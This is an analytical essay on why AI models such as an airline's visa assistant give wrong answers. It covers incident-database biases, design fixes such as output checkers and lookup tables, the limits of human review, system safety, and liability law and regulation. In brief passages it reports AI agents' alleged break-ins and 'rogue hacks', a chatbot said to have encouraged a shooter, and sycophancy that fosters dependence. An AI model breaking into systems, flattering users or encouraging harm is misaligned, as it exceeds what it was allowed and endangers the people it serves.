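Both collections could describe every incident accurately and still produce wrong figures because of which incidents they include. Engineers write postmortems about faults they can find and fix, and journalists would rather cover a chatbot that invents court cases than one with a misconfigured server. Adding more incidents of the same kind would make each figure more precise without correcting this bias.

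A rise in reported incidents does not show that each conversation has become riskier. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users, and found 2 in 2024 and 12 in 2025. They then estimated the number of relevant conversations, mostly from figures published by OpenAI. By their estimates, bad responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. These estimates are rough and treat other companies' chatbots as if they were ChatGPT. The researchers' own model gives only a 59% weight to the conclusion that use grew while the rate of harm fell.

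Editors' choices affect the numbers too. The latest additions to the AI Incident Database include many from Kosovo because Atherton noticed election videos there and decided to search for older local cases. The totals also depend on what is counted. In November 2026, the OECD's monitor of news reports listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards, nearly 12 times the highest number in the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to classify that database's incidents and tags about half of them as intentionally caused. A scammer's fake video may cause serious harm, but the system that made it did what the user asked, so it isn't an error in the sense used here.

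Larger collections have the same weaknesses. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examined 1,901 incidents and warns that media-based databases miss unreported ones and favour large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, says that sudden, alarming events get recorded but slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely do. It also assigns one main failure to each incident, which hides any second root cause. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) collected 9,705 news articles and notes that its sources don't cover the repairs companies make privately, which would reveal the most about software.

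None of these counts shows that most errors are structural, nor can they show the opposite, since news reports would miss most software faults even if such faults were very common. They do show that certain failures happen, and an engineer can use them as a list of things to test.

A company could measure the percentage for its own system. The airline's staff could check a random sample of logged conversations, including ones nobody complained about, and draw 200 wrong answers at random from the errors they find. The airline could then repair one part of the software, such as the step that cuts off long pages, and rerun each request several times with and without the repair. If the repair reliably corrected 60 of the 200 answers, the bug would be a root cause of about 30% of the airline's errors, give or take six percentage points. The figure would apply only to that assistant and that period.

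## Can better design remove these errors, or do they need outside oversight?

The airline's engineers can repair the bug that cuts off the visa page, but they can't change how the industry scores its models, and they probably had no say in whether the airline should use an assistant for visa questions. Design responses change the model, the product around it or the task it performs. Governance responses include changing the rules and incentives for the people who build and use the system, bringing in outsiders to check it, and deciding whether anyone should deploy it. The two overlap because a rule often works by forcing a design change.

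### What engineers can fix

Design changes have worked well against errors with a known cause. In Hu and colleagues' test, adding factual profiles to the prompt removed 97% of the errors. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, batch-invariant kernels eliminated the variation at temperature zero, and neither fix needed a regulator.

O'Neill (2026), in *Grounded Inference*, proposes confining the model inside ordinary software. Ordinary code does everything it can, and the model handles only the parts that require interpreting language. A separate program, the only one that communicates with the model, checks each output against fixed rules. If an output fails, the program can query the model again up to a set limit, such as three attempts. After that, it stops the automatic process and passes the case to a person. Where possible, O'Neill would have the model write a short program that engineers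 can test, instead of processing the data itself.

O'Neill reports no measurements, but simple arithmetic shows what such a check can do. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer and blocks 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 90 right answers and 2 wrong ones get through, so about 2.2% of accepted answers are wrong. If the system allows three attempts and they fail independently, all three are blocked for only about one request in 2,000, which then goes to a person. Retrying doesn't lower the 2.2% error rate among accepted answers, but a better checker would.

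A format check would catch none of the airline's errors, because "no visa needed" is a well-formed answer. O'Neill's example is an agent that repairs broken data feeds. It runs the model's code in a sealed test environment, which is a real outside check. To check whether the results make sense, however, it queries the model again in a fresh session with the documentation attached. This is in tension with the paper's claim that models can't reliably correct their own reasoning.

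The airline could go further and stop relying on the model for visa rules altogether. The model would only pick out the nationality, destination and dates from the customer's message. The customer could correct these on screen, and ordinary software would then look up the rule in a table that staff maintain. The table could still be out of date, but staff can find a wrong entry and fix it once for everybody. This design seems to me better than any amount of checking afterwards, though it makes the assistant less useful. Someone with two passports may not fit any row of the table, and some questions, such as whether to leave a partner, can't be answered from a table.

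Engineers also protect systems with spare parts. Gorbunova, in *Why Generative AI Fails*, suggests applying this idea from reliability engineering by checking one model's work against another's. If two models are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on one request in 10,000. If the second model is also wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, both are wrong on one request in 200. Models from different companies often give similar answers to open-ended requests, so nobody should assume their errors are independent without measuring them.

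### A hundred thousand errors a day

At 10 million requests a day, an error rate of 1% means 100,000 daily errors, and a rate of 0.1% still means 10,000. Most of them may be harmless, but if one error in a thousand makes someone miss a flight, then at the 1% rate 100 people a day will miss one.

An assistant that gets 1% of questions wrong might still be an improvement. If employees would get 2% of the same questions wrong, the assistant halves the number of errors. It's hard to show that a system's error rate is far below 1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, a company would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen answers and find no errors.

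Many companies promise that a person will check the output. Medicine has some of the best evidence on how well this works. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a cut of about 88%. If reviewers caught the same share of the chatbot's 100,000 daily errors, they would still miss about 12,000.

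Someone checking a visa answer would probably do worse than a clinician, because the clinician usually knows what happened in the consultation, while the person checking the visa answer has to look up the rule. The review also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the person checking has to notice something that isn't there. An answer based on a cut-off visa page has this kind of fault.

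Review also takes time. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Chatbot answers are usually shorter, but reading 10 million of them at ten seconds each would still take about 3,500 people a full eight-hour shift. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real-world pilots made little use of AI-drafted replies to patients, that nearly all the drafts needed editing, and that time savings were inconsistent. These results don't show how many errors the reviewers missed.

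A company could have people check only the answers that a detector flags as suspicious. If the detector caught 90% of the errors and wrongly flagged 5% of the good answers, it would flag 585,000 answers a day, of which 90,000 would be errors. About 200 people could read these at ten seconds each. If they caught errors as well as the medical reviewers did, about 21,000 errors a day would still reach customers, nearly half of them missed by the detector. The reviewers would also see five or six good answers for every bad one, so they would be tempted to approve everything.

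Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with a system's output. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* describes how Idaho used a faulty formula to limit disability assistance. Officials who heard appeals said, "It's beyond my authority and my expertise to question the quality" of the result. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) relays a warning that human oversight can become "rubber stamping", with frontline staff blamed for failures they could hardly have prevented.

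Dobbe recommends designing the work so that people can catch errors. An operator should have more than one way to keep the system safe, enough time to act in small steps, and a chance to see and undo a mistake before it does damage. For an agent that issues refunds, waiting a day before sending the money might do more good than adding a second reviewer.

### Who chooses and who pays

Even a good repair has no effect until someone decides to pay for it. Suppose the assistant saves the airline $0.50 per request. It is wrong 1% of the time, and each error costs a customer $100 on average, so the expected harm is $1 per request. The airline compensates one affected customer in ten, which costs it $0.10 per request. It therefore gains $0.40 per request, while its customers lose an average of $0.90.

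Now an engineer offers to halve the errors for $0.20 per request. The repair would prevent $0.50 of harm per request, but the airline would save only $0.05 in compensation, so it has little reason to accept. If it had to compensate everyone, it would want the repair, but the assistant would still cost more than it saved. These numbers are invented and leave out damage to the airline's reputation, which can be a strong incentive when customers can see the errors and go elsewhere.

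Many people judged by an automated system can't choose a different one. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (by Raji, Kumar and colleagues) opens with Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, which falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams taken by foreign students. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results but began cancelling visas. About 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won.

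None of these systems was a chatbot, but they show that the choice to deploy can fall to people who won't suffer from the errors. Raji and colleagues therefore consider self-regulation far from adequate. Companies can audit their own products, but they rarely publish the results and have no incentive to. Raji and colleagues see more promise in buyers who write performance requirements into their contracts, and in existing consumer protection agencies, since regulators can easily find authority to act when AI doesn't work.

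They also describe tasks that no system can do, however well designed, such as inferring from someone's face whether they are a criminal. A better model would not help because a face doesn't contain that information, so the only sensible response is not to deploy the system.

A chatbot that is right 99% of the time plainly works for most people, and somebody has to weigh its benefits to them against the harm to the rest. Raji and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a product that doesn't work needs no weighing of pros and cons. The US standards agency NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. The airline's engineers can measure the likelihood, but the consequences depend on what the customer does with the answer. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its 2024 profile for generative AI offer guidance on managing such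 risks, but both are voluntary, so they do little to change the airline's calculation. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* also mentions complaints that such frameworks are often too abstract for the people who build systems.

### When no single part has failed

Suppose the model receives the official visa page intact, and the page is accurate but covers only British passports. The customer has a different passport and doesn't mention it. The model summarises the page correctly, and the customer reasonably believes the answer. The gate staff then correctly refuse to let the customer board, even though every part of the system worked as its designers intended.

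Accidents like this are the subject of system safety, a branch of engineering that deals with aircraft and other dangerous technology. Dobbe applies the ideas of Nancy Leveson, one of the field's pioneers, to AI. Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system of machines, people and institutions, so reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. On this view, an accident happens because nobody set or enforced the constraints that would have kept the system out of a dangerous state.

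An analyst starts by naming the dangerous state, or hazard. For the airline, the hazard might be a customer about to travel based on an entry rule that doesn't apply to them. The analyst then turns the hazard into constraints. For example, the assistant must not state a rule until it has the customer's nationality, and the airline must not take payment until the customer has seen the official requirements.

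Each constraint needs a controller, either a person or software, to enforce it. Dobbe says the controller needs a goal, the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an accurate model of the process. The airline may well fall short on observation. Its gate staff meet the passengers who lack a visa and its engineers have the chat logs, but nobody compares those cases with the logs.

The same scheme extends upwards to managers, regulators and legislators. Each level constrains the one below and depends on information coming back up. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* gives an example from 2023, when ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and payment details. Italy's data protection authority restricted the processing of Italian users' data and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done. OpenAI blocked access in Italy, fixed several violations and resumed the service. Although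 this was a privacy breach rather than a wrong answer, it shows that an outside authority can force a quick change in a product.

Outside investigators can also find design faults that a company overlooks or plays down. After a fatal crash in 2016, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed a white trailer against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers must stay alert. US investigators found that the system could not identify a truck crossing its path and that its design let drivers disengage from driving for long periods. Dobbe concludes that Tesla should either enable the system to detect such trucks or restrict it to places where missing one can't cause a crash.

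Leveson distrusts the search for root causes because investigators tend to stop at a technical fault or a careless operator. This is a fair warning about how people investigate, but it doesn't rule out root causes in the sense used here, since a missing constraint is also a condition that someone can change. The danger is testing only the causes that are easy to test. It is easier for the airline to rerun its software with the bug repaired than to find out how last year would have gone under different management.

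Some other parts of the theory fit chatbots better than others. Leveson traced nearly all serious software accidents over two decades to flawed requirements, not coding errors, whereas the compiler fault that Anthropic found in 2025 was a coding error. The theory also holds that systems drift towards higher risk under pressure to cut costs, which seems to fit better. Anthropic drifted in a similar way when it chose the version of Mythos 5 trained without the exercises on impossible tasks, although it did so because staff found that version more usable, not to cut costs.

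Leveson calls blame "the enemy of safety", since people who fear punishment don't report problems. If a regulator fined every company that published a frank account of its faults, companies would soon publish fewer such accounts.

Dobbe argues from cases like these and does not measure how much the method would reduce AI errors. Dobbe admits that AI's flexibility makes the method hard to apply. Constraints are easier to write for a visa assistant than for a chatbot that will discuss anything, so system safety depends on the same narrowing of scope that engineers recommend. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the International AI Safety Report, welcomes that report's mention of system safety but criticizes the wider debate as too focused on technology.

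### Changing the scores for everyone

A company that wants to fix an error may put itself at a disadvantage by doing so. Kalai and colleagues compare hallucination with a chatbot's habit of opening its answers with "Certainly". A developer can fix that habit by adding one test, because dropping the word hardly affects the model's other scores. Hallucination is harder to fix because teaching a model to abstain when it is unsure lowers most of its scores.

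Kalai and colleagues call hallucination a socio-technical problem because reducing it requires both designing penalties for wrong answers and persuading the people who run influential leaderboards to adopt them. They also deny that hallucination is an inherent deficiency of language models, so they favour better design. But the design they want requires many organisations to act together. That coordination is a form of governance, though it needs no law if the people who run the leaderboards agree.

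A single company can do somewhat more on its own than this suggests. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. The company presumably valued the new model's far lower error rate more than a few points of accuracy. Shared scoring discourages such a choice but doesn't prevent it.

### Who can change what

The table shows who can remove or reduce each cause. The last column is for companies, like the airline, that buy access to a model and build a product on it.

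| Cause | Who can change it | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and rounding | The company that runs the model | Test many wordings, and require approval for actions such as refunds |
| Facts the model hasn't reliably learned | The developer, by training the model to abstain | Supply documents or a lookup table |
| Scores that reward guessing | Organisations that run benchmarks, and the developers that compete on them | Ask suppliers for error rates as well as accuracy |
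| Missing or outdated sources | The buyer, and whoever publishes the sources | Keep the collection current and complete |
| Use that differs from training | The developer, with broader training; the buyer, with a narrower task | Test on real requests, before launch and after each change |
| Group bias | The developer, in post-training | Decide on a target, and change only the group in test cases |
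| Rewards for agreeable answers | The developer | Adjust the system prompt |
| Faults in the software that runs the model | The company that runs the model | Keep logs and report sudden changes |
| Faults in search and other added software | The buyer | Repair them |
| A task that no model can do | The buyer's managers, or a regulator if they won't stop | Don't deploy the system |

The airline can remove some of these causes but can only work around others, so an order making it solely responsible for accuracy would leave part of the problem unsolved. Customers don't appear in the middle column. They can check the official page themselves, but this protects only the traveller who checks and leaves the error in place for others.

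### What happened after incidents, and whom people hold responsible

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* used a language model to extract organisations' reported responses to AI failures from 9,705 entries in three incident databases, with one news article for each entry. The model labelled 2,803 entries, or 29%, "No mitigation taken", and the share ranged from 5% in the AI Incident Database to 35% in the OECD's. The label doesn't establish that an organisation did nothing, because it also covers articles that don't describe an AI incident. The study also used the first article linked to each incident, which may have appeared before anyone had time to respond.

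The researchers then classified the responses in 6,893 entries, with up to five labels for each. The ranges below cover the three databases.

| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action, including lawsuits | 34–45% |
| An investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation or other financial and market measures | 13–16% |
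| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

Legal action appears in the study more often than restrictions on the system, but news reports miss most private repairs. Denial is probably undercounted too, since a company that stays silent rarely makes the news. Above all, the study records what people reportedly did or promised without checking whether they did it or whether it worked, so it can't show whether design or governance prevents more errors.

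Americans who use these systems most often want governments and companies to act. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States in August 2025 for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, and asked an open question about who should address the potential harms. Regulators and government bodies came up in 48.9% of answers, AI companies in 46.7%, a shared effort in 29.5% and users in only 11.6%. Answers could name several parties, so the figures overlap. Many respondents thought the companies were best placed to fix the problems because "They built it", and wanted governments to make sure the companies did so.

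The sample isn't representative of the country, since 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey. When asked what might go wrong in an everyday situation, many participants described errors they could see, such as invented facts or poor answers, but few mentioned how developers collect data or release their models. Li and colleagues cite an earlier American survey in which people gave governments and individuals significantly more responsibility than corporations, so how much responsibility people assign to companies may depend on whom researchers ask and how.

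## Who is answerable when a system errs?

If a customer misses a flight because an airline's language model gave them false information, and asks for the ticket to be refunded, the airline could reply that every language model sometimes makes things up, so nobody is to blame. Whether this defence works depends on the kind of harm, the country and the law the customer relies on.

### An airline that blamed its chatbot

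The best-known case closely resembles the invented one. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer included a link to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid full fare in both directions and applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking, but the airline refused.

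*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, treats the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt won by proving that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless in making the statement, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, but it didn't explain why customers should check one part of its site against another. Moffatt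 had paid $1,630.36 in Canadian dollars and should have paid $979.48, so the damages were $650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

The decision has less to do with AI than its fame suggests. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The airline never argued that such errors were unavoidable. Rivers didn't examine how it had tested the chatbot, so the decision doesn't establish how much care would have been enough. Air Canada also relied on contract terms it failed to submit, and a company with a clear disclaimer might do better. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautioned fellow lawyers that this was a "low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), on Barry Sookman's blog, calls it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed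 tools.

The law of negligence suggests that an airline can still be liable for errors it calls inherent. If a company knows that its assistant is wrong 1% of the time, it can foresee that some customers will lose money. It has to take reasonable steps, such as showing customers the official page before they pay, though it doesn't have to prevent every error.

Blaming an AI agent also fails under American hacking law. In August 2026, Techdirt reported that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had ruled that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" of a computer. It is harder to determine which person did the accessing.

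### When is a design defective?

Moffatt lost money, but a person injured by a chatbot's error can try product liability, the law on dangerous products. In the United States, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, and a warning defect if the seller's warnings were inadequate. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of the law, which many state courts follow, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative makes the product unreasonably unsafe.

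To meet this test, a plaintiff names a change and argues that it would have reduced the harm. Naming a root cause is the same kind of claim, but here the change must also have been reasonable. Suppose a health chatbot causes an average of $0.50 of injury per request, and asking users about emergency symptoms would prevent $0.30 of it at a cost of $0.20. A court would probably consider this a reasonable alternative, but probably not if asking cost $2 or drove most users away.

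The claim that an error was inherent therefore matters a great deal under this test, but the company has to defend the whole product, not just the language model. Even if a model can't avoid inventing some facts, the product could look them up or decline to answer. A plaintiff could cite Kalai and colleagues' finding that GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors when nobody told it to guess. The company could reply that the model then left most questions unanswered, and the court would have to weigh safety against usefulness.

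The test isn't universal. In California, a plaintiff can also win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. If the case is decided by weighing risks and benefits instead, the company has to prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks.

### The American cases

None of this applies unless a chatbot is a product. The leading decision is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit that a mother brought after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that the company had designed its Character.AI app to manipulate users with realistic characters. In a May 2025 order, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the federal judge treated the app as a product where the claims arise from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

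The line between an app's expression and its design will be hard to draw for false statements. A wrong drug dose is expression, but the lack of any check on doses is part of the design. Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to attribute a bad answer to a missing safeguard.

The judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, so the order doesn't establish that the design was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no verdict on that question. The order still matters to later cases. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes it as an extension of the design-based reasoning that courts had applied to social media. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) describes courts working out how terms such as "product" and "defect" apply to AI.

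*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did so in June. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, which is closer to misrepresentation than to design defect. But they also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company set out to make users dependent, and their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Many private suits are proceeding together in California's courts.

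One plaintiff there, a Florida pastor, alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. If the case reaches trial, the court may have to decide whether the advice caused the delay, which is a difficult question given Bean and colleagues' finding that people often don't act on a chatbot's suggestions.

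In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case. It argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

False statements about people can also lead to defamation claims, which don't depend on whether a chatbot is a product. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a court refused in July 2026 to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't make Google liable.

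### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product, even when a company supplies it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The original text covered products that reached the market "after 9 December 2026" and kept the 1985 rules for products from before that date, so neither set of rules covered a product released on the day itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May by changing the date to 8 December, so the new rules start with products released on 9 December. Older chatbots stay under the 1985 rules unless a company modifies them substantially.

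A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless or that a reasonable alternative design existed. The existence of a better product on the market doesn't by itself prove a defect.

The Directive deals almost directly with the claim that errors are inherent. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm, and a warning doesn't make a defective product safe. The Directive allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the science of the time. That defence doesn't cover defects that were known but unavoidable, and hallucination is among the best-known faults of language models. A company would do better to argue that the public doesn't expect a chatbot to be right every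 time.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult for someone who can only ask the chatbot again. The rules help in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. This includes a failure to keep logs that the law requires.
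- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the person has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

An airline that puts its own name on an assistant counts as a manufacturer, and the model's developer can be liable too if the model was a defective component. The injured person can then claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies can divide it between themselves. This suits errors with several root causes, because the injured person doesn't have to work out each company's share of the blame.

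But the Directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data that isn't for professional use. The customer who misses a flight because of a wrong visa rule and the job applicant whom a biased system rejects would both have to use other laws. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent, and points out that the Directive won't change who pays for lost money.

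It is also unclear how far the Directive covers bad advice. It states that "information is not, however, to be considered a product", with e-books and media files as examples. A company could argue that a false medical answer is information, and the patient that the software produced it. American courts face much the same problem when they separate an app's design from the ideas in it.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

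Professionals are also answerable for chatbot errors they rely on. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 because the lawyers hadn't checked the cases and had stood by them after the court questioned whether they existed. The judge did not object to lawyers using AI.

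American federal rules require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they file a document. This duty applies even if the technology they used is inherently prone to inventing cases. If anything, when that tendency is known, it is harder to excuse a lawyer who doesn't look the cases up. The tribunal in Moffatt's case put no such duty on a customer, who isn't trained or paid to check the airline's statements.

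AI Hallucination Cases, a public database maintained by the researcher Damien Charlotin, collects court decisions about material that AI invented. It had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025 and has continued to grow. Many entries involve people without a lawyer. The database includes only inventions that a court noticed, so it can't show how often they appear in legal filings.

### Duties before anyone is hurt

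The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply even if no one has been harmed, unlike product liability. The strictest are for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems to be appropriately accurate throughout their use and must state the accuracy in the instructions, but the Act sets no general minimum. Providers must also monitor the systems after release and report serious incidents. Employers and others who use the systems must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the systems, and keep logs.

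None of these duties has practical effect yet. In July 2026 an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Even then, an airline's visa assistant for customers probably won't count as high-risk, so the accuracy duty won't cover it.

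According to Sidhu and colleagues, a provider will have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. These include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring system that discriminates could therefore lead to a report, but errors that caused a thousand missed flights probably wouldn't. Providers don't have to report near misses.

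Other parts of the Act already apply. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. Since August 2026, chatbot providers have also had to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, but this duty does not include warning them that it may be wrong.

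A voluntary EU code explains how developers can meet their duties on serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the part about who within a company must answer for those risks. Under the code, the company has to assign responsibility for overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and checking that this management works. It also has to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

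In the United States, California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report certain critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, defines these incidents the same way. The definition covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, so it excludes everyday wrong answers.

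The federal government relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire their auditors before the standards exist. A company that advertises its commitments and then ignores them could face claims like those of the attorneys general, who cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research.

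| Rule | What it mainly asks for | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation (Canada) | Pay for losses from careless statements | In force |
| US product liability | Design products safely, warn users, and pay for injuries | In force, but courts are still working out how it applies to chatbots |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Pay for injuries and for damage to property or data | For products released from 9 December 2026 |
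| US court rules for lawyers | Check citations before filing | In force |
| AI Act, powerful general-purpose models | Reduce serious risks and report incidents | In force |
| AI Act, chatbots | Tell people that they are talking to a machine | In force |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Make the product accurate, monitor it and report incidents | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical incidents | In force |
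| White House accord | Set up internal controls and hire outside auditors | Voluntary, with the first deadline on 31 December 2026 |

The first row is the most useful for the airline's customer, because a report to a regulator may lead to a repair but not to a ticket refund.

### Does liability deter useful systems?

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew last year to simplify EU law. Stanciuc reports that members of the European Parliament argued over the withdrawal in October 2026. Socialists and Greens want a new law, but Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. Much of the Act isn't in force yet, and it doesn't itself provide compensation for victims. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the new law to cover testing as well. The Product Liability Directive exempts a company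 that hasn't yet put its product on the market or into service, so it may not cover harm from a model still in testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses this problem and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the several companies behind one product.

The more serious objection is that liability could drive useful systems off the market. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the possibility that lawsuits will "extinguish the AI industry", but also that early wins might give plaintiffs false hope. Liability could remove a useful system because the company pays for the harm it is liable for but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the health chatbot is worth $2 per request to its users, earns the company $0.20 and causes $0.50 of injury. If the company had to pay for every injury, it would lose $0.30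 per request and shut the service down. Users would then lose a net benefit of $1.50 per request.

Supporters of liability reply that it gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators from both parties make this argument for civil and criminal liability. The test of a reasonable alternative design partly answers the objection, because it doesn't make a company pay for every injury. Suppose a safeguard costing $0.05 per request would prevent $0.30 of the $0.50 in injuries. If no other reasonable safeguard exists, a company that adds this one owes nothing for the remaining injuries and earns $0.15 per request. Without the safeguard, the company owes $0.30 per request for the injuries it could have prevented, and loses $0.10.

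The objection is therefore strong against making companies pay for every error, but much weaker against making them pay only for avoidable ones. It still applies somewhat in the second case, because lawsuits are expensive and juries can mistake an unavoidable error for an avoidable one. A large developer can absorb that risk more easily than a small company with a useful product.
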